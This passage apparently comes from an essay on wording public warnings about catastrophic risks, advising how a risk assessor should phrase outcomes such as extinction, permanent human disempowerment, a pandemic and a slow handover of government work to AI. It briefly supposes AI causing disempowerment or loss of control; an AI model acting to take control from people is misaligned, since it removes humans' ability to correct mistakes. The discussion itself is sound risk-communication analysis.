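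The new version describes each outcome in words that need no definition. It separates extinction from disempowerment because some readers expect one without the other. It also gives a date, which prevents the confusion that changed Hubinger's ten years to four.

What a public warning asks people to support matters as much as the probability it gives. "Urgent action" could mean anything from a new committee to a worldwide ban, so people can support it without agreeing on what to do. Saying how the action would be funded makes it less attractive, but Coleman and colleagues' results suggest that support for a priority means little until people compare it with the alternatives.

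If there is room for another sentence, the assessor could add that nobody would be left to rebuild after extinction, and that people who had lost control for good could not correct the mistake. Many readers will not think of this on their own. The assessor should leave out descriptions of a glorious future because, although they would probably persuade more people, they would rest on a guess.

The other two cases need different wording. A summary of the pandemic case should give the death toll and explain that society would probably recover, without calling the disease existential to make it sound more serious. For the slow handover, "extinction" would be wrong, and "loss of control" might make readers picture a rogue machine. It would be clearer to write that within 15 years the ministry will be unable to pay disability benefits without AI, and to ask for money to keep enough trained staff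 to pay them by hand.
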